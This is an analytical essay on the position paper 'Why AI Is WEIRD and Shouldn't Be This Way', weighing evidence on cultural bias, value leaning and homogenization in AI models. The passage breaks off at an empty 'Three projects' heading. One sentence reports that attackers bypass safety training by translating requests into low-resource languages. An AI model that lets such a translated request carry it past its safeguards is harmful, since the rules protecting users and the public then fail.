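# Rada Mihalcea's argument that AI is WEIRD and should serve everyone

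## What the paper claims and what WEIRD means

In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way* (2025), Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues argue that a narrow part of humanity builds artificial intelligence and benefits most from it. They call for AI for everyone, with everyone and by everyone: systems that work for all groups, use data and judgements from all groups, and are designed by a globally diverse workforce. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Psychologists use the term for the populations that most of their studies sample. Mihalcea and her colleagues apply it to AI only in part.

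Ten people wrote the paper. Rada Mihalcea of the University of Michigan and Oana Ignat of Santa Clara University contributed equally as first authors. The ten count twelve cultures among them, based on the countries they come from or now live in: China, Germany, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Romania, Rwanda, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. "Culture" here means a country, although they later note that the word also covers social norms, daily habits, artistic taste and much else. Half of them work at American universities, four at Michigan.

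Mihalcea and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 9 October 2024, and it appeared on 11 April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI-25, a large AI conference. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) lists it among the presentations by senior members, under "Summary Sky Papers". In this position paper, the authors cite other people's findings and illustrate them with six short invented stories, but report no experiments of their own.

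Mihalcea is a computer scientist who works on human language. She directs Michigan's AI laboratory and is a former president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society in that field. She has also raised the paper's theme in public. In University of Michigan's interview *Shaping the future of AI*, she hopes for AI that works well "for those of different backgrounds and abilities", without using the word WEIRD. On 30 April 2025 she gave the opening keynote at NAACL (2025), the conference of the association's chapter for the Americas. The conference's special theme that year was language processing in a multicultural world. Mihalcea (2025) said in a post that the talk was about "the power of learning from many cultures", which she expected to bring better systems and more innovation.

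The paper gives two different reasons for wanting AI to serve everyone. The first is that if much of the world is missing from the data, the models and the tests, models will make mistakes about those people, and the mistakes will spread into every application that relies on the models. The second comes from anthropology, which the paper draws on to argue that humans owe their success less to individual intelligence than to "collective cultural brains", that is, to learning from one another across generations and cultures. The authors fear that a very large model acts like a single "super-human" that makes cultures more alike and erases what they know. This second worry would remain even if models made no more mistakes for one group than for another. It depends on models really having that effect, and the authors rely on citations to show that they do.

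### Where the word comes from

In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the acronym to criticize their own field. They cited an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology, which found that 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialized countries with only 12% of the world's population. Researchers wrote about "people" or "humans" as if such samples represented the whole species. Henrich and colleagues also compared results across societies, in areas from visual illusions to moral reasoning, and found that WEIRD subjects were often at the extremes.

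People who apply the word WEIRD elsewhere tend to overlook two limits of the original argument. Henrich and colleagues arranged their evidence as a series of contrasts: industrialized societies against small-scale ones, Western against other industrialized societies, Americans against other Westerners, and university-educated Americans against other Americans. They used these contrasts to present the data and warned readers not to treat them as a single scale from less WEIRD to more. They also left personal values out of their review because psychologists already expected values to differ between societies, so there was no false assumption of universality to correct. Much of the later discussion of AI is about values, and it uses the word in a way its inventors did not.

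The term WEIRD had reached computing before Mihalcea and her co-authors took it up. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) cite a count of papers from 2016 to 2020 at CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers. Of those papers, 73% focused on Western populations. This is still the psychologists' complaint about whom researchers study. Mihalcea and her co-authors go further by applying the word to AI itself, though with care. In a footnote to their AAAI paper, and again in the abstract on the conference's website, they write that "we do not fully adopt this term for AI", because AI's current scope "does not perfectly align with the WEIRD dimensions". They still believe that today's AI has a similarly "weird" coverage, particularly in "who is involved in its development and who benefits from it".

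The reservation is easy to miss under such a title. In it, the authors make one claim about who makes AI and another about who benefits from it. They do not claim that each of the five adjectives describes AI, and they do not mention values there, although they discuss them in the body of the paper.

### How people make an AI system

The AI pipeline is the series of stages in which people collect data, label it, train a model and evaluate it. Labelling, also called annotation, means attaching judgements to data, such as the name of the object in a photograph or a verdict on which of two answers is better. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text or images. Alignment generally means making a model behave as people intend, but in the paper it means the training after pretraining that shapes how the model uses what it knows. Developers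 evaluate the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models. Besides these technical stages, the authors want to change who does the work and the incentives that steer it.

Mihalcea and her coauthors distinguish two kinds of bias that can enter during training. Knowledge bias comes from what the pretraining data contain or lack, and alignment bias comes from the preferences a model is given during alignment. Suppose a model never suggests a Romanian dish when someone asks for a festive menu. Its pretraining data may include almost nothing about Romanian food, or they may include plenty, but the people who rated its answers preferred other menus. The two problems produce the same output but need different fixes.

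To address knowledge bias, the authors suggest training on data from the culture in question or wording the request carefully. A common way to word it is country prompting, where the user tells a model to answer as a person from a named country would. Where people's preferences differ, the authors point to pluralistic alignment, which means aligning a model so it can serve people who hold different values, instead of giving it one averaged set of preferences.

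### Three claims under one label

Calling AI WEIRD can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Uneven performance means a system makes more mistakes for some groups, languages or places than for others. Stanford University (2025) gives the example of language models that work well for the 1.52 billion people who speak English, less well for the 97 million who speak Vietnamese, and worse still for the 1.5 million who speak Nahuatl, an indigenous language of Mexico. To check a claim like this, researchers need tasks with right answers so they can count errors.

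Value leaning means that a model's answers to questions of value resemble those of some populations more than those of others. These questions usually have no correct answer. For example, the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of values in many countries, asks whether most people can be trusted or whether "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". Zhou and colleagues put such questions to a model many times and compare how often it picks each option with how often people in a given country pick it. This measures how closely the model's answers resemble those of each country, but a survey can't show whether a strong resemblance to one country is a fault.

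Unequal participation means that some groups have little or no part in making AI systems and deciding what they are for. The evidence is about which people and institutions annotate the data, design the models and fund the work, so one could establish unequal participation without running a model.

The three may well be connected. The authors think that bias can come from how developers frame data collection and from what annotators believe. If so, a narrow group of makers would tend to produce systems that work best for people like themselves and answer as they would. This causal claim is plausible, but one of the three can change without the others. A model might be as accurate in Vietnamese as in English and still answer the question about trust much as a Dane would. A company might hire from fifty countries but keep training on the same mostly English text, and a speaker of Nahuatl would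 notice no improvement. So evidence that models lean toward Western values doesn't establish that they make more mistakes for everyone else, or that hiring more widely would change either problem.

### Putting a number on WEIRD

Zhou and colleagues' study of language models and human rights includes a method for deciding which countries are WEIRD, which helps in judging how well the label fits. They adapted the method from earlier work on research samples, and they measure each country in five ways.

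| Letter | What Zhou and colleagues measure | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| W | Whether the country is Western, yes (1) or no (0) | Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilizations |
| E | Average years of schooling among adults aged 25 and over | United Nations Development Programme |
| I | Capacity to manufacture goods competitively | United Nations Industrial Development Organization |
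| R | National income per person, adjusted for prices | World Bank |
| D | Political rights | Freedom House, an American non-profit organization |

Years and dollars do not add up, so they first bring all five to a common range. For a measure *x*, the normalized value is

(*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

where "lowest" and "highest" are the values found among the countries compared. The bottom country gets 0, the top country gets 1, and the others fall in between. The score is then the plain average:

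WEIRD score = (W + E + I + R + D) / 5.

W is either 0 or 1 and makes up a fifth of the average, so a country outside the West cannot score above 0.8 and one inside it cannot score below 0.2. Zhou and colleagues still find Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong in the high-scoring group, because they score high enough on the other four letters. The researchers follow Huntington, a political scientist who defined the West by religion, language and shared roots in ancient Greece and Rome, in excluding Turkey, even though it belongs to NATO. They count every country in the European Union as Western.

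The score is convenient, but it is the kind of single scale that Henrich and colleagues warned against. Because it is an average, high income can offset weak political rights, as though the two were the same kind of thing. It also gives each country one number, which hides differences among people within it.

### Cases that do not fit

In one of the paper's invented stories, Petru, an 11-year-old boy in Romania, asks an AI system for male role models. It suggests Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist dictator whom Romanians overthrew in 1989, because "he played a significant role in the Romanian history". The authors offer this as an example of how an outsider's view of a country can clash with how people there see their own past.

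Petru's story is a poor example of a model leaning toward Western values. Romania belongs to the European Union, so it is Western on the scoring above. One could reply that Romania is poorer than the United States or Germany and would score lower overall, so the label would predict Petru's trouble in a country that is only somewhat WEIRD. This has some force, but it is hard to see what is Western about the answer he gets, since few parents in Paris or Chicago would hold up Ceaușescu to a child either. The system seems to have treated fame as merit. According to the paper, models fail in such cases either because they lack the cultural knowledge or because they do not recognize when to apply it, and the story is compatible with both.

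Maya's story is even harder to fit to the acronym. She is a school administrator in a Canadian city who adopts an AI tool to tailor lessons to her students. The tool misunderstands students who write in the local French dialect or gives them wrong output, but students who write in English have no such difficulty. This happens in a rich democracy, to speakers of a variety of a major European language. Adjusting Canada's score would not account for the difference, because both groups of students live in the same country and attend the same school. The difference probably comes from how much text of each kind the developers had. Neither story is evidence of how often such things happen, but both show that the harm the paper describes is not limited to people outside the WEIRD category.

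China raises the opposite problem, because it is neither Western nor democratic but is one of the leading developers of AI. Qwen, one of the five models that Zhou and colleagues examine, is Chinese, and its training concentrated on Chinese and English. If WEIRD described who builds AI, China ought to have only a marginal role, like Rwanda and Uruguay.

Mihalcea and colleagues are more careful in the body of their paper than in its title. They write that a few countries dominate AI research and development, but not that all of these countries are Western. That claim is compatible with China being one of them. China's success does nothing for people in Rwanda or Uruguay, who have no more say over a model from Hangzhou than over one from San Francisco. But the complaint is then about how few countries take part, and it would hold just as well if none of those countries were Western or democratic.

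## Evidence that AI systems favour some populations

Mihalcea and colleagues focus more on uneven performance than on whose values AI systems lean toward, and they trace that unevenness through the pipeline from data to evaluation. They rely heavily on two figures, writing that 37% of the world's population has limited or no internet access and that 75% of the annotators on a popular platform live in the United States. Both figures are old, and the first has changed a good deal since.

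### Missing data and missing annotators

In another of the paper's invented stories, Chinasa sells African bath sponges and puts photos of them on a website. When sales stay low, she types "sponge" into an AI-powered image search, and only one of a hundred results looks like the sponges she sells. The story illustrates what happens when developers train AI on data that leave out much of the world.

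Another possible explanation is that most people who type "sponge" into an English-language search engine want the kitchen kind. An engine that served them well would rank Chinasa's products low even if its model recognized them perfectly. Telling the two explanations apart would require searching for African bath sponges by name and counting how many correct pictures came back.

Developers collect most training data by copying text and images from the web, so internet access matters to the argument. The paper takes the 37% from *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) by Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, three of its own ten co-authors. The figure originated with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, whose *2.9 billion people still offline* (2021) gives it as the share of people who had never used the internet. That share leaves out people with limited access,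 so the paper's wording, if anything, understates the problem in 2021.

The share of the world's population that is offline has since fallen from 37% to an estimated 24%, or 2 billion people (ITU, 2026). But 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Even among people with a mobile broadband subscription, those in high-income countries use about six times as much data a month as those in low-income countries.

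Lack of internet access can't be the only reason some populations are underrepresented in datasets. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites researchers from the Data Provenance Initiative, who traced the origins of more than 1,800 datasets. Most came from Europe and North America, followed by East Asia. Creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2%, far below those continents' share of internet users.

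The annotator figure comes from Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*. Mechanical Turk is Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. The researchers posted a 30-second survey there every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017 and collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 workers. Of these workers, 75% were in the United States and 16% in India. Indian workers were more willing to take the survey, so the researchers estimated the true Indian share at 10% to 14%.

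These shares change over time. *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2010) found that about 50% of workers were American and 40% Indian. Amazon restricted enrolment from abroad in 2012, which probably accounts for part of the change. Difallah and colleagues also estimated that about half the workers leave within some 400 days, so few of those counted in the 75% can still be there. The figure also covers everyone on one marketplace, including many who mostly answer academic surveys. It is good evidence of who was available for annotation work ten years ago, but weak evidence of who rates answers for today's chatbots.

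### Photographs of rich and poor homes

Nwatu and colleagues tested CLIP, a model released by OpenAI in 2021 that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. They used Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of everyday household objects and activities in 63 countries, each labelled with the household's monthly income. They sorted the photographs by income into four groups of about equal size. If the collection held, for example, 200 photographs of toilet paper, they took the 200 photographs that CLIP scored highest for that phrase and checked how many of them showed toilet paper.

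| Monthly household income (US dollars, adjusted for prices) | Average match score, all topics | Toilet paper photographs found |
|---|---|---|
| 27 to 195 | 0.233 | 7.3% |
| 195 to 685 | 0.250 | 36.7% |
| 694 to 1,998 | 0.257 | 69.9% |
| 2,001 to 19,671 | 0.256 | 86.5% |

Across all topics, CLIP missed 86.5% of the photographs from the poorest group. Of the 199 topics with photographs from all four groups, 137 showed a similar pattern. Two larger versions of CLIP also gave photographs from the poorest homes the lowest average scores.

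Toilet paper is an extreme case because some poor households use grass, leaves or newspaper, and the collection labels those pictures "toilet paper" too. Nwatu and colleagues accept that CLIP would be expected to do badly on them. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether a label describes what a thing looks like or what it is for, so the problem is partly one of annotation. On average, CLIP also scores no higher for the richest group than for the one below it. The disadvantage is mostly at the bottom of the income range, so the study supports a claim about poverty better than one about the West. It can't fully separate the two, because most of the European homes in the collection are in the upper two income groups and about half of the African homes are in the lower two.

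The study supports the paper's concern about evaluation. For "toilet" and "wardrobe", CLIP found more than 80% of the photographs from the richest homes and less than 15% of those from the poorest, a difference that a single average over all homes would have hidden. According to Mihalcea and colleagues, most benchmarks lean heavily toward English-speaking and Western cultures, and many leave out languages that have no written form. Developers who rely on such benchmarks cannot detect failures for other languages and cultures.

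CLIP is now five years old, and these numbers are dated. A more recent study, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026), told three models, one each from the United States, Poland and China, to answer World Values Survey questions as people of a given country, sex, age and education would. The survey records what such people actually answered, so a poor match is a mistake even though the subject is opinion. On a distance scale where 0 is a perfect match, the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.436 on Chinese respondents, the worst result for any pairing of model and country. None of the three models did best on its home country.

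These are small models, far from the strongest of 2026. Older systems clearly performed unevenly, and some recent small ones still do, but these results can't show how large the gap is in the systems most people now use.

### Placing a model on a map of values

A model's skill in a language does not guarantee that its answers match the speakers' values, so *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared models' answers with national opinion data. The language of a question can also change the advice a model gives. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, researchers gave models the same information about a depressed friend in English and in Chinese. The models judged the depression more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist in English than in Chinese.

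Joseph Henrich, who helped coin the acronym WEIRD, co-wrote *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023), a study of a language model. The researchers gave the model psychological tests already used in many countries. On tasks about thinking style, its answers most resembled those of people in WEIRD societies. The resemblance fell as populations became culturally more distant from those societies, with a correlation of −0.70. This is strong for a comparison of that kind, although it leaves about half of the variation between populations unexplained.

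Other researchers place models on the Inglehart-Welzel Cultural Map, a chart of countries that two political scientists drew from survey data. The version for models uses ten survey items, including happiness, trust, respect for authority, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion are ever justifiable. Researchers first take each country's average answers and put them on a common scale. They then apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of answers on which countries differ most. The first two combinations, PC1 and PC2, give the coordinates:

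*x* = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

*y* = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A higher *x* means more weight on self-expression (tolerance, participation, personal choice) and less on survival (physical and economic security). A higher *y* means more secular and less traditional values. A model answers the same ten questions, and the same formulas turn its answers into a point on the same plot as the countries.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, did this with five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. All five gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The team also tried country prompting. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that it brought the later models closer to the real answers for 71% to 81% of countries. That is a large effect for one added sentence, but it did not help for the other 19% to 29%, and users have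 to know to ask for it.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models of American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese origin. The ten they could place all fell in the self-expression half of the map. They could not place the other two because Llama3.1-8B, from the American company Meta, never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model aimed at Arabic speakers, never answered the one on national pride.

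The models agree only on *x*, which places them in the same half of the map but still allows very different positions. On the other axis they range from −1.72 to 3.96, and four of the ten fall on the traditional side, away from the secular, self-expressive corner where Scandinavia and much of Western Europe lie. Most of the twelve models date from 2024 or earlier. The one recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is at (1.28, 0.39), closer to the middle than most of the others.

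### How much of a position is noise

A model's answer to a survey question can change when someone simply asks again, or asks in slightly different words. Nguyen and Ahmad wanted to know whether such changes are small enough for a position on the map to mean anything. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of spread. To get σ_seed, the researchers asked a question ten times in the same words and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. For σ_prompt, they used 30 versions of the instructions, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of describing the person answering. σ_culture is the spread of average answers across the twelve models, not across countries as its name suggests.

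In an invented example, a model's answers on a ten-point scale have a spread of 0.6 across seeds and 1.2 across wordings, while the averages of different models have a spread of 1.5. The ratio of noise to differences between models is (0.6 + 1.2) / 1.5 = 1.2. Because the noise is larger than those differences, a single answer can't reliably distinguish this model from the others. If the spreads across seeds and wordings were 0.3 and 0.6, the ratio would be 0.6 and the comparison would be more reliable.

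The real ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%). It did so on six questions out of ten for GPT-4o and on none for Qwen2.5-3B. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The count of 49 depends on how one defines noise. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two spreads, which they describe as a conservative upper bound. If the two sources of noise are independent, one would usually combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. In the invented example, this lowers the noise from 1.8 to 1.34 and the ratio from 1.2 to 0.89. The ratio also rises when models agree with one another, even if each is fairly steady. If the spread between models in the example were 0.6 instead of 1.5, the ratio would rise from 1.2 to 3, even though the model itself had not changed. So a high ratio shows that one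 can't tell the models apart, but they could all still lean the same way.

Nguyen and Ahmad also cite an earlier study by Khan and colleagues (2025), which tested five leading models and found three failures in cultural evaluations. Results changed with how the researchers asked the questions, a model's match with a culture on some questions did not predict its match on others, and prompts did not reliably make a model answer as a given culture would. The second failure is a problem for any map based on ten questions, even if a model answers those questions consistently.

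The general leaning remains despite all this. Random noise would scatter models on both sides of the map, but all ten are on one side. The friendly and combative tones pushed them further toward self-expression on average. Every model got the same ten questions in English, so a flaw in the test could still produce this pattern, and repeating the test would not reveal the flaw.

### Advice instead of survey answers

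People are more likely to ask an assistant what to do about their parents than to ask it to rate the importance of God. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as if from imaginary users in ten countries. In one, a woman's husband expects her to give up her career after the wedding, and in another, the eldest child of ageing parents has an offer of work abroad. Some prompts were in English and others in the local language, and some named the user's country. Two other language models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted the country's own score, taken from the World Values Survey, from the scores for the replies.

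The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, and it was widest on marriage and women's careers. The models' advice on whether to challenge a manager was slightly more deferential than expected from the surveys. Japan was the only country where the advice was more group-oriented than the survey scores, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training data.

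The direction of these gaps is more reliable than their size. The study takes each dilemma's survey score from one loosely related question, such as attitudes to divorce for a dilemma about an arranged marriage. India's score on women's careers is 2.08 in the study's text but 1.00 in its table. Japan has the maximum score of 5 on four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice on those could score as more individualist, and part of the Japanese exception may be an artefact of the scale. Nigeria is at or near the minimum on four, which leaves little or no room for advice to score as less individualist and so inflates its gap.

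The scores of the replies do not depend on the survey. They averaged 4.23 for American users, about 3.9 for Nigerians and about 3.0, the middle of the scale, for Indians. The models therefore did adapt to Indian users, and their replies look too individualist only in comparison with the survey scores. They adapted much less to Nigerians. The two models that scored the replies may share the lean of the models they judged, and their scores correlated only moderately, at 0.575. Still, this test and the map could be wrong for different reasons, and both point in the same direction, which makes the general leaning more credible than the position of any single model.

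### Whether training data explain the leaning

Tao and colleagues attributed their result to the make-up of the training data, but Nguyen and Ahmad's tests of four Chinese models suggest that this is not the whole explanation. If it were, models trained on a lot of Chinese text should move toward China, and these four did not do so consistently. All four fell in the self-expression half, and two, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-6B, were close to GPT-4o on that axis. The poor match between Qwen3-4B and Chinese respondents is a similar result from a different method.

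AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, is weaker evidence because its placement relies on a made-up answer to one of ten questions. It had no answer on national pride, and without one it can't be placed relative to countries. Nguyen and Ahmad filled the gap with a neutral value, purely as an illustration, and the model landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Middle Eastern country nearby.

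Asking the questions in English may have made the Chinese models' answers more Western. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a study in which Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared seven models with people in 64 countries, using prompts in eight languages. Prompting in a country's own language improved the match with its people only modestly. The models still matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst.

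A model's origin does make some difference. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with the Chinese model ErnieBot and found distinct cultural perspectives, and Zhou and colleagues' human rights study found Qwen less WEIRD than some rivals. But developers differ in more than their pretraining data. Czolgowski and Iyasele also cite work by David Rozado, who found that chat models lean left on political tests while the same models before fine-tuning are close to neutral. If the same is true of cultural values, much of the leaning is what Mihalcea and her co-authors call alignment bias, and adding a great deal of Chinese or Arabic text to the pretraining data might not remove it.

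## What AI for, with and by everyone would require

Mihalcea and colleagues give two reasons for changing how people build AI. The first is uneven performance, which extends to security. Attackers can get past a model's safety training more easily in languages with little training text, and the authors think this leaves underrepresented groups especially vulnerable. The danger is probably wider, since an attacker anywhere can translate a request into such a language.

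AI that serves some people less well also makes them do extra work, which an error count would not record. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. They randomly chose 65 of the participants to get autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, but the difference between the groups is not reliable. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, and Indians more often had to change what they had accepted. The researchers conclude that Americans benefited more, which is true of the benefit per suggestion but not of the total time saved.

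### The argument from cultural evolution

The second reason draws on Joseph Henrich's work on how cultures evolve, and one can set it out in four steps:

1. Humans have succeeded as a species mainly because they learn from one another across generations and cultures, and less because individuals are clever.
2. This learning keeps producing new ideas only if groups differ in what they know and do.
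3. A very large AI model acts as a single "super-human" that makes cultures more alike and erases what they know.
4. Widespread use of a few such models therefore endangers a source of innovation.

The argument depends on an unstated second step. If learning from others were all that mattered, a model that gave a Romanian potter access to Chinese techniques would speed up cultural evolution. The worry must be that too much contact makes groups converge before they have tried out different ideas. Research on group problem solving gives this some support, since partly connected groups have done better than fully connected ones.

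Dong and Yakura (2026) tested parts of the second and third steps in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to write metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class. One group wrote without AI. A second group first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group thought of their own metaphors, and the AI only suggested ways to explain them.

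To measure variety, the researchers turned each metaphor into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. Dong and Yakura compared each metaphor with the average of all the others on the same topic in the same condition, so a higher number means less variety.

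| Writers | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI helped explain the writer's own idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers, who had 34 first languages among them, produced more varied metaphors than the native speakers. AI-supplied ideas reduced variety in both groups, and the difference between the groups was no longer detectable, though a direct test of whether AI had narrowed it was inconclusive. AI help with explanations did little to reduce the variety of the metaphors themselves. So the third step holds for this task when AI supplies the ideas. The experiment didn't test whether more varied metaphors lead to more innovation, and writing a metaphor about a messy room is very different from developing a new crop or medicine.

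Independent raters found the metaphors written with AI-supplied ideas more apt and better explained, so each writer has a reason to use AI even though it makes the metaphors as a group less varied.

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indian and American texts were more alike when people wrote with AI, with average similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54. AI moved Indians' writing toward unaided American writing more than it moved Americans' writing toward that of Indians, though both shifts were small (0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations). An Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one who had AI suggestions wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". A simple program that guessed each writer's country from the leave emails alone was right 82.9% of the time for emails written without AI and 60% for those written with it. The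 statistical tests of similarity treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although they come from 118 people, so the results are less certain than the reported significance suggests.

Outside such experiments the evidence is weaker. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied entries to programming contests on Kaggle. The code had become more alike in its wording, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found a flaw in many studies that compare online writing before and after ChatGPT. A forum can appear to converge just because people write longer posts. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured their similarity with one widely used model, which gave 0.904 at ten words and 0.968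 at 150. This difference is eight times the rise that Liu had earlier reported as a sign of growing sameness on Reddit.

Randomized experiments are much less vulnerable to this problem. Liu and Shu reanalysed one such experiment on short stories and found that the AI-assisted stories were still more alike. Burtch's study compares periods, so its finding that approaches did not converge also needs caution.

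The larger fear is that variety will be lost for good. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* (2026) describes an opinion piece, based on a review of recent studies, that warns of a loop in which AI output becomes part of shared knowledge and then trains the next models. This is plausible, but short experiments like these can't test it.

Even if all four steps are right, more inclusive AI may not be the remedy. A model that worked equally well in every language would attract more users, and if they all took their ideas from it, variety could fall faster than it does now. The paper's two reasons can therefore conflict, because the first favours making AI good enough for everyone to use, while the second is a worry about everyone using the same AI.

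Much may depend on how people use AI. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) works out mathematically when personalized models can keep writers different from one another. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, non-native speakers who chose to work with the AI in their own language produced the most varied metaphors of anyone using AI. There were only 84 of them and they chose the language themselves, so this is only tentative evidence that good support for more languages could sometimes serve both aims of Mihalcea's paper.

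### Three demands and fifteen recommendations

Mihalcea and colleagues define the three demands by the parts of the AI pipeline that each one covers.

- **For everyone** means that AI systems represent everyone and perform evenly across groups. Developers evaluate them with inclusive measures and culturally diverse benchmarks, and incentives balance profit with social impact.
- **With everyone** means that developers use diverse sources of data, diverse annotators and annotation standards that allow for differences between people.
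- **By everyone** means that a diverse group of developers builds the systems, that model designs are unbiased, and that applications address real problems in people's lives.

Unbiased model design doesn't fit well under "by everyone", because it describes the product rather than who makes it. In principle, a team from one city could achieve it even where a team from fifty countries failed. Mihalcea and her coauthors may believe that only a diverse team is likely to produce an unbiased design, but that is a causal claim, and putting it into a definition makes it harder to test.

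The paper ends with fifteen recommendations in five areas. The last column below follows the authors' own assignment of topics to demands.

| Area | What the authors recommend | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Build transparent, responsible models; collect data from more cultures and groups; set inclusive annotation standards; involve communities early | With |
| Models | Reduce knowledge bias and alignment bias; improve performance across groups; protect underrepresented users from security failures | By (design), for (performance) |
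| Evaluations | Measure results for minority and majority groups; create benchmarks for more cultures and languages | For |
| Incentives | Encourage companies to balance fairness with profit; shape government agendas to spread benefits; encourage long-term philanthropic support | For |
| People | Train and hire a diverse workforce; form equal research partnerships with communities; focus on the experience of those affected | By |

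Mihalcea and her coauthors don't rank their fifteen recommendations, estimate the costs or name who should carry out each one, though they acknowledge that each "requires concrete steps". A company or ministry that can afford only two gets little help in choosing. The closest thing to guidance is a remark in the paper that even small amounts of diverse data can improve performance, which would make data an inexpensive place to start.

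### Meeting one demand without the others

In one of the paper's invented stories, Aarav wants to bring an AI teaching tool to villages in India. Its developers had evaluated it with measures designed for Western learning styles, which reward individual achievement and competition. In villages where people value working together, the tool fails to engage the children and its results are misleading. This is a failure of AI "for" everyone. More Indian data or annotators might not fix this, because developers could train the tool on lessons from those villages and still score it by how far each child gets ahead of the others. However, the story treats India as a single collectivist society, which is a crude way to describe how hundreds of millions of children learn.

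In a second story, a company launches a diagnosis app in a rural Nigerian community without involving local patients or health workers. The app mistakes common rashes from heat and sun for severe conditions, and people receive treatment they don't need. The story is meant to support AI "by" everyone, but a foreign company could solve this particular problem by buying photographs of heat rash labelled by Nigerian doctors. Participation would matter more in earlier decisions about what to build, because local nurses might have said that they needed something else, or no app at all. The paper cites work on when researchers should not build a system.

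Hiring Nigerian engineers would not guarantee that kind of knowledge. A software engineer from Lagos who works in California may know little about rural clinics and has no mandate to speak for their patients. The authors partly anticipate this objection. They ask for a diverse workforce, but also for equal research partnerships in which technologists respect communities' sovereignty and put their input first. They also note that people's experiences within one society differ with their social position. But they don't explain who may speak for a community, or what happens when its members disagree.

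Maria's story is about money. She runs a small technology company in Romania and wants to build an AI assistant for daily chores. She can sell it in the United States and Western Europe, where customers have more to spend, or in Romania and its neighbours, where people's values are closer to her own but the returns are less certain. If she chooses the richer market, her company would add to the diversity of AI's makers, but it would be building another product for Americans that does nothing for Romanian users.

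This is a serious objection to relying on the workforce for change, because new developers face the same market as the old ones. Mihalcea and her coauthors reply that companies may underestimate the profit in small communities, that governments can pay for what the market neglects, and that philanthropists can too. The first would be the cheapest solution if true, but they offer no figures for it. They acknowledge that government support is inconsistent, that countries that spend on good causes may fall behind those that don't, and that philanthropists have other urgent needs to weigh. They propose justifying the spending better by showing that it improves life for most citizens and raises productivity in the long run. Whether that persuades a donor presumably depends on what else the money could buy, such as vaccines.

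### Three projects

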